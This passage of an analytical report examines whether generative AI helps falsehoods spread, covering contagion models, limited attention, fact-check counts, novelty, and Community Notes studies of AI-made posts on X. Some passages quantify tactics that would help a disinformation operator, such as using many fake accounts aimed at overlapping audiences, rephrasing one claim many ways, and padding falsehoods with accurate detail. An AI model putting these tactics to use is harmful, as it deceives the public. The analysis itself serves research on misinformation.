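Suppose the water rumor spreads by simple contagion, and each exposure has a 20 percent chance of making a parent of an infant share it and a 5 percent chance for anyone else. Parents of infants tend to know each other, so they make up, say, one in ten of the people with one sharing contact but eight in ten of those with three. An analyst who does not know who has children will find that 6.5 percent of the first group share the rumor and 42 percent of the second. If each exposure had an independent 6.5 percent chance of leading to a share, only 18 percent of people with three sharing contacts would share the rumor. The analyst could mistake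 the gap between 18 and 42 percent for strong reinforcement, but it arises entirely because the second group contains more parents.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that separating influence between friends from their similarity generally requires strong assumptions about how influence works, or about whether the data include every relevant trait. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that contacts also tend to share surroundings. Ten neighbors who all misread the same maintenance notice might post the same warning without influencing one another.

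Differences between people can also hide real reinforcement. Suppose everyone has a strict threshold for sharing, but 10 percent of people need one source, 9 percent need two, 8.1 percent need three, and so on, each group a tenth smaller than the one before. The proportion who share after n sources is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is the same curve as for simple contagion with a 10 percent chance of sharing per exposure, even though most of these people would never share after hearing from only one person.

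Rumors also spread alongside other rumors. Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, studied two simple contagions that help each other spread. Suppose a second rumor is circulating, that the city is hiding lead in its pipes, and that people who have taken up both rumors are seven times as likely to pass on the water rumor, with a 35 percent chance instead of the usual 5 percent. When a tenth of the people sharing the water rumor also share the lead rumor, the average chance of passing it on is 8 percent, and when half do, it is 20 percent. The water rumor becomes more contagious as both rumors spread, just as it would if people needed reinforcement.

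The researchers proved that reinforcement and interacting rumors produce identical curves when everyone mixes with everyone. They then simulated 10,000 people on a clustered network and counted how many sharing contacts each person had at the moment of adopting. They could use these counts to distinguish simple contagion from the other two processes, but not to distinguish those two from each other. They concluded that measuring reinforcement by observing a real social system is "practically impossible", because nobody knows all the other ideas circulating in it. The randomized coupon experiment avoids much of this problem, since other influences should on average be the same for people with one and two encouraged friends.

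A process can resemble complex contagion even if no claims spread from person to person. Pond, Magsarjav and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Contagion Features without Social Reinforcement*, simulated people who write text half the time by drawing words from a common vocabulary and half the time by copying a few words from a random contact. They measured information flow by how well one person's past text predicted another's later text. Flow was weaker in denser networks and weaker between groups than within them, both of which are standard signs of complex contagion. Nobody in the model needs several sources, but a person with many contacts copies each of them less often, so less information flows from each one. Complex contagions also spread best at an intermediate degree of separation between groups, but this model showed no such optimum.

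The overall growth of a cascade doesn't reliably show reinforcement either. When Lee and colleagues simulated weak reinforcement, the growth curve looked the same as one without it, because few people have two adopting contacts while adopters are rare. Growth visibly accelerated only when reinforcement doubled the effect. They estimated that reinforcement about tripled the effect for the coupon, so reinforcement that strong might be noticeable in a cascade, but moderate reinforcement would not be.

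Simple and complex contagion are easier to tell apart when the network is known. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) uses the order in which people adopt, since well-connected people tend to adopt early under simple contagion but late under a fractional threshold. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) tries to identify the mechanism using only the adoption times of a person and that person's contacts, and also allows for spontaneous adoption. Both methods learn what each mechanism looks like from simulated contagions, and real rumors may not follow any of the simulated rules.

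*One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025) defines reinforcement as the rise in adoption from repeated exposure beyond what a model of equivalent separate exposures would predict. Measuring it therefore requires a baseline. In the coupon experiment, the baseline was the 2 percent that two independent friends would have produced. Data from social media platforms rarely provide one.

### When one source is enough

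There may be no single answer to whether falsehoods spread by simple or complex contagion. Centola and Macy distinguished juicy rumors from urban legends that need confirmation, but the difference may also depend on the listener. In *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks*, Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2024) built a model in which both kinds of contagion arise from the same mental process, without a built-in threshold.

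One model represents a person's outlook as a set of ideas joined by positive or negative links, where each link is a belief. For example, the ideas might be the water company, tap water and "good". Someone who thinks well of both the company and the tap water, and knows that the company supplies the water, has three positive links. The product of these links is positive, so the outlook counts as consistent. Someone who distrusts the company but still thinks the water is fine has one negative link and two positive ones, so the product is negative and the outlook is inconsistent. When a contact voices a belief, the listener's own version moves toward it, but also toward whatever would make the three links consistent.

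The person who distrusts the company may believe the rumor that the water is unsafe after hearing it once, because it resolves the inconsistency in their beliefs. The person who trusts the company tends to resist the rumor because it creates an inconsistency, and accepting it fully means changing two beliefs at once.

Aiyappa and colleagues simulated one person with 39 contacts and varied how many of them held the new outlook. If the person started with an inconsistent outlook, the chance of switching rose fastest with the first few contacts and then leveled off, as in simple contagion. If the person started with a different consistent outlook, the curve was S-shaped. As expected, random networks spread an outlook better among inconsistent people, while clustered networks spread it better among people who already had a consistent one.

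The model is a demonstration and was not fitted to data on real rumors, but it gives a plausible reason why experiments on different claims disagree and why one claim may have no single threshold. For example, the water rumor could spread at first contact among people who already distrust the company but need several sources to spread among everyone else.

### Is a falsehood like a virus?

Critics of contagion models object that the comparison with disease is misleading. A virus infects people whether or not they agree with it, but people who hear a claim consider who is telling them, how much they trust that person and whether the evidence fits what they know. Rabb and colleagues similarly criticized leaving out prior beliefs. Pond and colleagues object to treating information as discrete packets that people either adopt or don't, because much can pass between two people without any visible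 act.

In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander acknowledges that comparing ideas to drifting particles leaves out people's conscious decisions, but says the comparison still helps in thinking about how to reduce transmission. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues go further and argue that complex contagion can be a useful description of spread even when its mechanism is known to be wrong. On this view, a modeler can use the chance that someone shares a post to summarize many individual judgments without knowing how people reached them.

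That reply is reasonable for describing past cascades, but weaker for predicting what happens when people start to judge claims differently. If readers learn that many of the accounts in their feed are automated, they may trust all of them less, and an adoption curve measured beforehand will no longer apply. The critics' objection is therefore stronger for forecasts about generative AI than for Twitter data from a decade ago. Aiyappa and colleagues' approach of deriving the curve from how people weigh beliefs is one way to answer the objection, though it does not explain why people trust one source more than another.

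### Sharing and believing

There is little reason to think that false claims generally need several sources before people share them. Vosoughi and colleagues found that people retweet false claims more readily than true ones, and the reanalysis found no sign of a separate mode of spread. Additional sources probably still help. In the bot experiment, a model that counts separate sources predicted retweets better than one that counts exposures, and in the coupon experiment a second friend added much more than the first. The best working assumption is that one source is occasionally enough and that further sources raise the chance of sharing by more than simple contagion predicts. None of these studies measured how much more for a falsehood, and the threefold figure from the coupon experiment should not be used as an estimate.

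There is much less evidence about belief, because none of these studies asked people what they believed. Redeeming a coupon is a slightly better analogy for belief than retweeting because it takes some commitment, but it is still a decision about a product. The case that belief spreads by complex contagion is mainly theoretical. In theory, a story becomes more credible when different people tell it, and people resist claims that conflict with their settled outlook. Both arguments apply mostly to people who would otherwise doubt the claim. Someone already inclined to accept it may believe it the first time, so the number of sources a falsehood needs probably depends at least as much on its audience as on the falsehood itself.

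## Does a larger supply of falsehoods mean more spread?

With generative AI, one person can write a thousand versions of the water rumor in an afternoon. Whether that helps the rumor spread depends partly on whether people see more posts from the same sources or posts from more sources. In this section, adoption means sharing.

### More posts or more sources

Suppose each exposure to the rumor has a 2 percent chance of making a parent share it. Under simple contagion, ten exposures give an 18 percent chance of sharing and 20 give 33 percent, regardless of who wrote the posts.

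Now suppose the parent has ten contacts and shares the rumor only after three of them have posted it. If each contact has a 10 percent chance of having posted it, the chance that at least three have is 7 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, it is 32 percent. Doubling the expected number of contacts who have posted the rumor more than quadruples the parent's chance of sharing it.

| Supply | Exposures | Chance of sharing, simple contagion | Contacts who post | Chance of sharing, threshold of three |
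|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Baseline | 10 | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| Double | 20 | 33% | 20% | 32% |
| Quadruple | 40 | 55% | 40% | 83% |

Extra posts from the same account still count as one source, so the chance stays at 7 percent under the threshold model even if each contact who posts the rumor writes ten versions of it. This assumes that the parent saw the first version. If a parent notices any given post only 30 percent of the time, five posts from one contact raise the chance of noticing at least one to 83 percent. Repetition helps only until the parent has noticed one post from that contact.

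With the same numbers, an operator can more than double sharing under complex contagion by aiming fake accounts at a shared audience. Suppose half of all parents have contacts who each have a 20 percent chance of posting, and the other half have contacts who never post. The average is still 10 percent, but 16 percent of parents now share the rumor instead of 7 percent. Under simple contagion, the same concentration slightly reduces sharing, from 18 percent to 17. Cheap text is thus much more useful to an operator who can post it from many plausible accounts with overlapping audiences than to one who can only post more often.

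### Finite feeds

Both calculations assume that people see the extra posts, but people read a limited number of posts. Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, examined about 10 million scrolling sessions on the blogging platform Tumblr and found that users stopped on about 14 posts per session on average. If the number of posts doubles, users will probably still stop on about 14, so any added post they stop on takes the place of another.

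AI's effect on exposure to falsehoods depends on how much it adds to their supply relative to everything else. Suppose two of every ten posts available to a parent are false. If the number of false posts doubles and nothing else changes, four of every 12 are false, and a parent who reads ten posts sees 3.3 false ones on average instead of two. When falsehoods are rare, doubling them nearly doubles exposure, because the total number of posts barely changes, as when one false post in 100 becomes two in 101. But advertisers, hobbyists and utilities can use generative AI too, and if the number of true and harmless posts also doubles, exposure to falsehoods doesn't change.

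Qiu and colleagues built this limit into a simulation of 1,000 users with about 20 contacts each. At each step, one user either posts something new or reshares one of the most recent posts in their feed. The post goes to the top of every contact's feed, and the oldest post drops off the bottom.

The average reproduction number in this model follows from how often people post something new. If three-quarters of all posts are new, the other quarter are reshares, so the average post causes 0.25 reshares. If only half are new, it causes 0.5. The average post therefore spreads less when a larger share of posts are new. In a sample of a million Twitter accounts, about three-quarters of the average user's posts were new. The earlier calculation, in which twice as many seeds produced twice as many shares, held R fixed, but in a crowded feed R falls as the number of competing seeds rises.

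### A retracted explanation

Qiu and colleagues wanted to explain why false stories spread as well as true ones. They had data on Facebook shares of 1,125 news articles, of which 742 supported true claims or debunked false ones and 383 supported false claims or disputed true ones. The two groups were about equally likely to go viral.

When the simulated users reshared a post from their feed, they were three times as likely to choose one with a quality of 0.9 as one with a quality of 0.3, although three copies of the poorer post in the same feed canceled that advantage. Quality mattered less to a post's success when new posts arrived faster or users looked at fewer of them. The published article concluded that, under realistic conditions, low-quality information was just as likely to go viral as high-quality information. If so, falsehoods could thrive without any deceivers or gullible readers,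 because people were too busy to look at enough posts.

The researchers retracted the article on January 7, 2019, citing a software bug and a discrepancy in their modeling, according to an editor's note that PBS NewsHour added to its coverage, Akpan's *Study retracted* (2017). The note adds that one main result still holds: overloaded people are more likely to share low-quality information even when better information enters their feeds. But limited attention alone does not fully explain why misinformation goes viral.

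Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) explain in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* that the model makes low-quality posts as popular as high-quality ones only when it includes a few inauthentic accounts that have gained human followers. The corrected model therefore gives deliberate deceivers a larger role than the original did. Limited attention is still a good reason to expect extra content to crowd out other content, but it doesn't explain why false claims do as well as true ones. To do as well, falsehoods need some other advantage, such as greater appeal or organized promotion.

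### When readers check more carefully

In Qiu and colleagues' model, each user has a fixed amount of attention, but real people who keep running into falsehoods may become more careful. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (Danenberg and Fudenberg, 2026) models a platform whose users want to share true stories but must make an effort to recognize false ones.

At each step, one user draws a random story from the platform and sees how interesting it is. False stories are more likely than true ones to be very interesting. The user then decides how carefully to check the story, and more careful checking takes more effort. The credibility of false stories, θ, is the chance that a false story is not obviously false. If the user checks with probability a, a false story passes with probability θ(1 − a), while a true story always passes. Users who think sharing is worth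 the risk share whatever passes, which adds copies of the story to the platform. New true and false stories also arrive at a fixed rate.

More credible falsehoods fool more of the people who aren't checking, but they also lead people to check more. For a given mix of true and false stories, the best level of checking rises in proportion to credibility. Suppose the level of checking is 0.7 times credibility. At a credibility of 0.3, about 24 percent of false stories get past users. At 0.7 the figure is 36 percent, but at 0.95 it falls to 32 percent. Danenberg and Fudenberg suggest that a propagandist might therefore prefer only moderately believable stories, which don't put readers on their guard.

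The decline begins only when users check more than half of the stories they consider sharing. Under the model's assumptions about costs, this happens only if more than a third of the stories on the platform are false. The exception is when users are exactly undecided about whether to share very interesting stories, in which case more credible falsehoods always go with a higher proportion of true stories. A whole platform is unlikely to be one-third false, but the model can also describe a single issue, and posts about one contested rumor might well reach that level. For most topics, better-made falsehoods should get past more people.

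Producing more false stories never raises the long-run proportion of true stories, and users' reactions can make the damage worse. Suppose users share every true story they draw and 30 percent of the false ones, and each share adds ten copies. If one false story arrives for every four true ones, the platform settles at about 97 percent true, because users share true stories more often. If equal numbers arrive, it settles at about 88 percent. But if users stop sharing altogether once fewer than 90 percent of stories are true, nothing amplifies the true stories in the equal-supply case, and the platform drifts to 50 percent.

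In that last case, nobody shares anything, so every falsehood has a reproduction number of zero, yet half of what people see is false. A large supply of falsehoods can therefore do harm without any cascade, by discouraging people who would otherwise have shared something true.

Two platforms with the same supply can also end up in different states because of chance events early on, when there are few stories and each share has more effect. This suggests that a burst of AI-made falsehoods would matter most when a topic is new. Danenberg and Fudenberg cite as a possible example two Reddit communities about COVID-19 that began with similar users and content. After one became the official community, with stricter moderation, it attracted science enthusiasts, while the other became a hub for conspiracy theories.

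The model has no network and doesn't track how often anyone has seen a story. It can show how supply changes people's caution, but not how several sources together might overcome it.

### A disease model with generative AI

Some modelers have added generative AI to the equations of a disease model. In one model, 10,000 people move between five groups: those who have not seen a falsehood, those who have seen it but not forwarded it, those who forward it, those who stop after seeing a "forwarded many times" label, and those who continue after seeing the label. Another variable represents the activity of an AI system that produces misinformation. That activity grows with the number of people forwarding and fades when they stop.

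The modelers ran six scenarios, including ones with emotional content, trusted sources and early moderation. They reported that adding AI raised the long-run number of people forwarding the falsehood by 5.7 to 37.8 percent. The peak number rose from about 660 people to about 6,000 in the scenario with mostly accurate content, and from about 7,000 to 8,800 in the one with emotional content.

The model's assumptions guarantee that AI increases forwarding. In the equations, AI can expose more people to the falsehood and make those who have seen it forward it sooner. The modelers set the first effect to zero, on the grounds that platforms limit what people see. The second effect can only be positive, and it grows over time and with the number of people forwarding. The equations determine how large the increase is and how it differs between the peak and the long run, but only for the chosen settings,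 which the modelers did not fit to data on AI-made content.

Those settings assume a large AI effect. In the scenario with mostly accurate content, the long-run values imply that people who have seen the falsehood start forwarding it about 36 times as fast as they would without AI. Even so, the long-run number forwarding rises only from about 147 to 174, or 19 percent. The modelers reported 37.8 percent for this scenario, but that figure does not match their own values and is impossible in the model. AI can only speed up people who have seen the falsehood and not yet forwarded it, and without AI they are about 16 percent of the population. Even if they all started forwarding at once, long-run forwarding would rise by just under 20 percent.

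The model is therefore weak evidence about supply. It sets the effect on exposure to zero, which leaves out volume, and its "influence of AI" is a gain in appeal. Its more useful result is that even an enormous gain in appeal can have a small lasting effect if most people who see a falsehood would eventually have forwarded it or lost interest anyway. A brief surge could still do a lot of damage, for example if the water rumor peaks on the day a hospital needs parents to trust its advice.

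### Is demand the limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier made the best-known case that a larger supply matters little. They argued that misinformation was already easy to produce before generative AI, and that far more of it was online than anyone read. A small minority consumes most of it, often because they distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, and they already find as much as they want. Other people see little of it because they prefer mainstream sources. Extra supply would increase consumption only if there were unmet demand, and Simon et al. saw no sign of any.

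Finite feeds support this argument, but demand may not stay fixed as supply changes. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) models content makers who choose whether to put in effort, and consumers who choose whether to search for good content or take whatever comes. Searching is worthwhile only if the consumer's gain from seeing better items exceeds the effort of searching. In one example, the gain is at most 5 and the effort of searching is 10, so eventually nobody searches and nobody makes good content. This condition does not depend on the makers' effort or rewards, which fits the view that demand is decisive. But generative AI could make searching harder by giving poor content the look of good content, so a change in supply could weaken the demand for quality. The model concerns quality in general,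 and readers may mistake a well-made falsehood for high-quality content.

If the argument is right, AI-made falsehoods will mostly replace other falsehoods, and total consumption will stay about the same. Testing this requires figures on what people see, but the most widely available figures are counts of what fact-checkers publish.

### What fact-check counts measure

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, suspected that AI was involved in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though it noted that this was not a rigorous count (*Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, 2025). Its *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

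These figures do not form a clear trend. Full Fact published over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 63 a month, so 27 would be more than 40 percent of an average month's output. Either October 2025 was unusual, or the later figure counts something narrower than suspected AI involvement. Still, AI went from a novelty to a routine part of the charity's work, which is good evidence that the supply of AI-made falsehoods grew.

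Full Fact's staff look for claims in the news, on social media and in Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, and choose which to check. A minister's misleading statistic that led the evening news counts as one check, and so does a fake video that few people watched, so the number of checks doesn't show that AI accounts for nearly a quarter of the falsehoods people see.

AI's share of fact-checks can differ greatly from its share of views. Suppose 24 of 100 fact-checks concern AI-made content. If each AI item had 50,000 views and each of the others had 500,000, AI would account for 3 percent of views. If the view counts were swapped, it would account for 76 percent. AI's share of fact-checks can also rise because fact-checkers are looking harder for AI, or fall because the best fakes escape notice. And some people who now use AI would once have edited a photograph or miscaptioned an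 old one, so the AI share can rise while the number of falsehoods stays the same.

Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) describes a Full Fact report from the same year, which found that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. Writing a misleading sentence about a real statistic, for example, was already easy before AI.

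Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint study with the University of Westminster, comes closer to measuring exposure. It covers 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in the UK saw tens of millions of times. If the total was 50 million, that is less than one view per resident over 15 months, during which someone who looks at 14 posts a day would have seen more than 6,000. The sample is incomplete, so true exposure is certainly higher, but the views in the sample are compatible with Simon and colleagues' argument. The study also states that more people in the UK are exposed to more AI-made falsehoods than ever before. That is very likely true, but a sample from one period can't show it, and an increase in AI-made falsehoods would not show whether people see more falsehoods overall.

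The researchers judged 94 of the 112 items to be substantively false or misleading. They found that 46 of the 112 had a substantive potential to contribute to specific harms, from financial scams to social unrest, while the rest had little or no such potential. The number of AI-made falsehoods is therefore a poor guide to their consequences, even before considering how many people saw each one.

Averages over 15 months may also hide the occasions when supply matters most. After a sudden event, many people want information before reliable reports exist, so the unmet demand that Simon and colleagues looked for may briefly appear. In November 2025, after a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon in England, fake images of the attack circulated, and two AI tools told users they were genuine. People who would never seek out a conspiracy site may look at such an image when nothing better is available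 yet. The demand argument is persuasive for the steady background of misinformation, where the available figures give no reason to reject it, but it is much weaker for the first hours of a crisis, when an operator, or anyone with an image generator, can fill a gap that normally does not exist.

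## Does AI make falsehoods more novel or more shareable?

A falsehood can spread further with no increase in supply if each person who sees it becomes more likely to share it. If its reproduction number is just below 1, a small increase in that likelihood can make its spread self-sustaining. Generative AI might cause such an increase by making a post seem newer or more appealing. In this section, "adoption" means sharing except where the text refers to belief.

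### How novelty wears off

In most models, novelty raises the chance that an exposure leads to a share, and the effect shrinks as a claim ages or people see it again. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, estimated how fast this effect shrinks on Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. In their model, the number of people who know a story grows each minute by a factor of 1 + rX. X is a random number that reflects how many of them pass the story on, and r is the story's novelty, which starts at 1 and falls toward zero.

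Votes for 1,110 front-page stories suggested that novelty, r, falls as e^(−0.4t^0.4), where t is minutes on the front page. On this curve, novelty halves within about four minutes and falls to about a tenth after 69 minutes. By then a story has had half its growth on a logarithmic scale, so a story that will end with 16 times its starting votes has about four times its starting votes.

Wu and Huberman acknowledged that votes also slowed because stories moved off the front page. To separate the two causes, *Attention and Visibility in an Information-Rich World* (Hodas and Lerman, 2013) looked at Twitter users who had received a link exactly once. They were about as likely to retweet a link that had been circulating for ten days as one that had been circulating for one. Much of the apparent loss of novelty was therefore probably a loss of visibility. If so, an old rumor is still new to anyone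 who hasn't seen it, and an AI-written update can add novelty only for people who have.

Evidence conflicts on whether repeated exposure makes people more likely to share a claim. *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (2016) reports that on social media the first few exposures raise the chance of sharing and later ones lower it. In the experiment reported in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, people shared repeated statements more than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. The effect was small, less than a tenth of the difference in sharing between true and false statements.

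Part of the conflict may come from who sees a rumor repeatedly. Someone on Twitter who has seen a rumor five times without sharing it has probably decided against it, and people who follow many accounts see more repeats but give each post less attention. An experimenter who chooses which statements to repeat avoids both problems, but a survey doesn't reproduce the boredom of scrolling a real feed.

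### Are falsehoods more novel than true claims?

Vosoughi and colleagues suggested that people retweet false claims more than true ones partly because the false ones are more novel. They argued that new information is more useful for making decisions and makes the person who shares it look well informed. To test this, they picked about 5,000 users who had retweeted true or false rumors, along with about 25,000 tweets that had reached those users in the 60 days before the retweets. They used a statistical model to describe each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics, then measured how far each rumor's mixture was from those of the earlier tweets.

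They used three measures of distance. For a tweet that is entirely about one topic, one of these measures, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the natural logarithm of one divided by that topic's share of the earlier tweets. If water made up 10 percent of what a parent had been reading, the water rumor scores about 2.3, and at 1 percent it scores about 4.6.

False rumors were more novel than true ones on all three measures. Replies to false rumors also used more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true rumors used more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Vosoughi and colleagues did not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

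Their measure detects unusual subjects better than unusual claims. "The tap water is unsafe for infants" and "the tap water is safe for infants" would score almost the same, and so would AI rewordings of either. The finding therefore gives an operator a reason to choose a subject that people have not been reading about, but much less reason to think that rewording a familiar rumor would make people share it.

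### Many versions of one claim

Rewording can make a claim seem new, but it can also stop people from noticing that several contacts are repeating the same claim. Suppose a parent sees six posts about the tap water, and has a 10 percent chance of sharing a post that seems new, which halves with each repeat. The parent has an 18 percent chance of sharing at least one post if all six are identical, and a 47 percent chance if they all seem new.

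Suppose the posts come from six contacts, and the parent shares a claim only after hearing it from three of them. If all six posts plainly make the same claim, the parent shares it. But if each post blames a different cause, such as chlorine, lead or a burst main, the parent may see several unrelated claims with one source each and share none of them.

An operator would do best to vary the wording and keep the claim fixed. Varied wording might also make a person's contacts seem to have reached the same conclusion separately, which would give the claim the credibility that Centola and Macy thought people wanted from several sources. Language models can easily rephrase a fixed message, so rephrasing may be AI's largest contribution to the spread of a claim that needs reinforcement. The main 2026 experiments on AI-made news do not test this idea, because they never showed a participant two versions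 of the same story.

People also change claims as they pass them on. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (Eletreby, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) models this with two versions of a message that differ in how easily they spread. Each recipient has some chance of turning the version they receive into the other before passing it on.

Suppose each sharer reaches ten new people. Each of them has a 5 percent chance of sharing a dull version of the water rumor and a 20 percent chance of sharing a catchy one, so the reproduction numbers are 0.5 and 2. One in 100 people who share the dull version rewrites it as the catchy one, and nobody changes it back. A single dull post then has about a 0.8 percent chance of starting a cascade that sustains itself, and 100 dull posts together have a 57 percent chance. If one sharer in ten rewrites the dull version,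 ten posts have about a 53 percent chance. Making these rewrites ten times as common therefore raises the chance of a cascade about as much as posting the dull version ten times as often.

Eletreby and colleagues found that models with one unchanging version can correctly predict whether a large cascade is possible and how large it would be, but get its probability wrong. In the example, a model with only the catchy version would give a single post an 84 percent chance of starting a large cascade. An analyst who studied only the version that went viral would make the same mistake, because its success is weak evidence of how many dull versions failed first.

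They also simulated people who receive both versions at once and pass on a mixture. The mixture may be more or less contagious than either version, and it can make the size of a cascade jump abruptly as the message becomes more contagious. Two versions of a rumor might form a more contagious mixture if they support each other and a less contagious one if they contradict each other. *Spreading Processes with Mutations over Multi-layer Networks* extends the model to several settings, each with its own chance of transmission, and suggests applying it to misinformation that changes as it moves between platforms.

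A new version can also spread widely without being any more shareable. In the simplest case, everyone can reach everyone else and everyone eventually shares the claim. If one sharer rewords it, the chance that the new wording reaches at least k people, including its author, is about 1/k. Half of all rewordings go no further than their author, but about one in 1,000 reaches at least 1,000 people. The average reach is about seven people in a population of 1,000 and 14 in a population of a million, and it keeps rising with the size of the network. Juul therefore concludes, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, that a variant's expected impact is very large even when it has no advantage in contagiousness. So an AI-written version that reaches a million people doesn't prove that AI made the claim more shareable.

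### Partly true claims come back

Some claims return for months, reaching a new audience each time. In *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025) asked whether false stories return more often than true ones, or whether the stories that return are those whose truth is unclear. They collected 1.9 million tweets about 123 stories that Snopes or PolitiFact had rated on a five-step scale from false to true, and treated the three middle ratings, "mostly false," "mixed" and "mostly true," as ambiguous.

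A day counted as a peak if it had more tweets about the story than any other day within a week on either side, and at least a tenth as many as the story's busiest day. The average story had about three peaks, but almost half had only one. The researchers compared a model in which the number of peaks changes steadily from false to true stories with one in which it is highest for ambiguous stories, those rated in the middle of the scale. The ambiguity model was 6.6 times as likely as the falsehood model. The falsehood model did no better than a model that ignored the ratings. A model combining both effects did best, but in several checks the effect of falsehood weakened or disappeared, while the effect of ambiguity remained.

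Neither effect predicts much about how often a story returns. The best model explained less than 7 percent of the variation between stories, so most of the variation comes from something else, such as events that put a subject back in the news. The sample has only nine stories rated "mixed," and stories rated "mostly false" had the most peaks, so the finding is largely about falsehoods with some truth in them.

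An earlier study of Twitter rumors, *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, is consistent with this. Tweets that supported a rumor got by far the most retweets while nobody had yet confirmed or refuted it. Retweets dropped sharply once the rumor was resolved, even when it turned out to be true. Kauk and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that uncertainty keeps people looking for more information.

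If ambiguity makes claims resurface, AI may help a falsehood most by surrounding it with accurate detail. A fabricated video of a water company executive confessing to poisoning infants is easier to judge than a post that cites the real maintenance notice, chemical name and safety limit but draws a false conclusion. A language model makes such a post easier to write for someone with no knowledge of water treatment.

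### How AI-made posts did on X

The largest studies of how AI-made falsehoods spread use Community Notes, a system in which users of X, formerly Twitter, attach explanations to posts they consider misleading. X shows a note publicly if users who usually disagree both rate it helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts with helpful notes from January 2023 to January 2025. They used a language model to classify a post as AI-made if a note mentioned AI-generated content. This identified 6,024 posts, or 7.3 percent.

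The AI-made posts got more engagement than the other misleading posts, but the gap shrank once the researchers controlled for each post's topic, tone, believability and harmfulness, its images or videos, the account behind it and the month.

| Measure | Average difference for AI-made posts | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |
| Impressions (times X displayed the post) | +40% | +12% |

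These figures imply a much smaller gain in appeal. With 16 percent more reposts and 12 percent more impressions, AI-made posts got only about 3 percent more reposts per impression. Using the raw averages, they got about 17 percent fewer reposts per impression. The calculation is rough, since it combines separate estimates and reposts themselves create impressions, but most of the extra reposts seem to have come from extra views. A 3 percent gain would raise a reproduction number of 0.9 to about 0.93, which makes cascades somewhat larger but not self-sustaining.

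About 19 percent of the AI-made posts were entertainment, compared with 10 percent of the others, and 4 percent were about health, compared with 11 percent. The AI-made posts were also more likely to include an image or video and tended to come from accounts with fewer followers. A language model rated 77 percent of them as having low believability, compared with 62 percent of the others. Human coders mostly agreed with its ratings when comparing pairs of posts, but nobody asked the people who saw the posts whether they believed them. Across the whole sample, more believable posts got fewer likes and impressions. If the ratings are right, many people shared AI-made posts because they were fun to look at.

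In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied images and videos over a longer period. Their dataset, CONVEX, contains more than 150,000 pairs of a post and a note, so a post with two notes may appear twice. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the pairs into AI-made content, edited content and genuine content with a misleading caption. Misleading captions accounted for 60 percent of the images and 76 percent of the videos, while AI-made content accounted for 16 percent of the images and 13 percent of the videos.

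They counted a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies together put it in the top 1 percent for its month. For each type of content, they divided its share of viral posts by its share of all posts, so a value of 1 means the type went viral in proportion to its numbers. AI-made images averaged 1.56 and AI-made videos 1.25, while genuine images and videos with misleading captions were slightly below 1. At a value of 1.56, if 16 percent of a month's images were AI-made, they would account for about a quarter of the viral ones.

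Most of this attention came from likes. AI-made posts had fewer reposts and replies per like than posts with misleading captions. Likes also largely determine which posts count as "viral," since posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' sample got about seven likes for every repost. A post can therefore enter the top 1 percent without many people passing it on.

A like can still help a post spread, because platforms use likes when deciding what to show people. A network model that follows claims from contact to contact leaves out this route. The route also matters less for a claim that spreads only when people hear it from several sources. If X shows the same AI-made video of brown tap water to a million parents, each of them has heard the claim from only one account, probably a stranger's.

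### Only flagged posts count

Both studies include only posts that somebody flagged, and people may flag AI-made posts differently from others. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-made falsehoods and 1,000 other falsehoods, and in each group 100 posts get 100,000 views each and 900 get 1,000 views each. Users flag half of the popular posts in both groups. Among the obscure posts, they flag 5 percent of the ordinary falsehoods but only 1 percent of the AI-made ones, because a silly image that few people saw doesn't seem worth flagging. The flagged AI-made posts then average about 85,000 views and the other flagged posts about 53,000. The AI-made posts appear to get 60 percent more views, even though the two full groups get the same number.

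Something like this may be happening on X. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made images typically received their first Community Note after 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for images with misleading captions, and that AI-made posts received fewer notes. This suggests that users were slower to object to them, though it does not show how many of these posts they ignored.

Other errors could hide a real advantage. An AI-made image that fooled everyone would have no note and so would appear in neither study. Drolsbach and colleagues also relied on notes to identify AI, but Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the notes on AI-made images did not explicitly mention AI. The comparison group therefore probably included some AI-made posts, which would make the two groups look more alike. It is unknown whether these errors overstate or understate the advantage overall,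 so the 16 percent gain in reposts is weak evidence that AI content has an advantage and weaker evidence of its size.

Neither study includes true posts. Both compare AI-made falsehoods with other falsehoods, so they cannot show whether AI has widened the gap between falsehood and truth that Vosoughi and colleagues found.

### Sharing AI-made news in experiments

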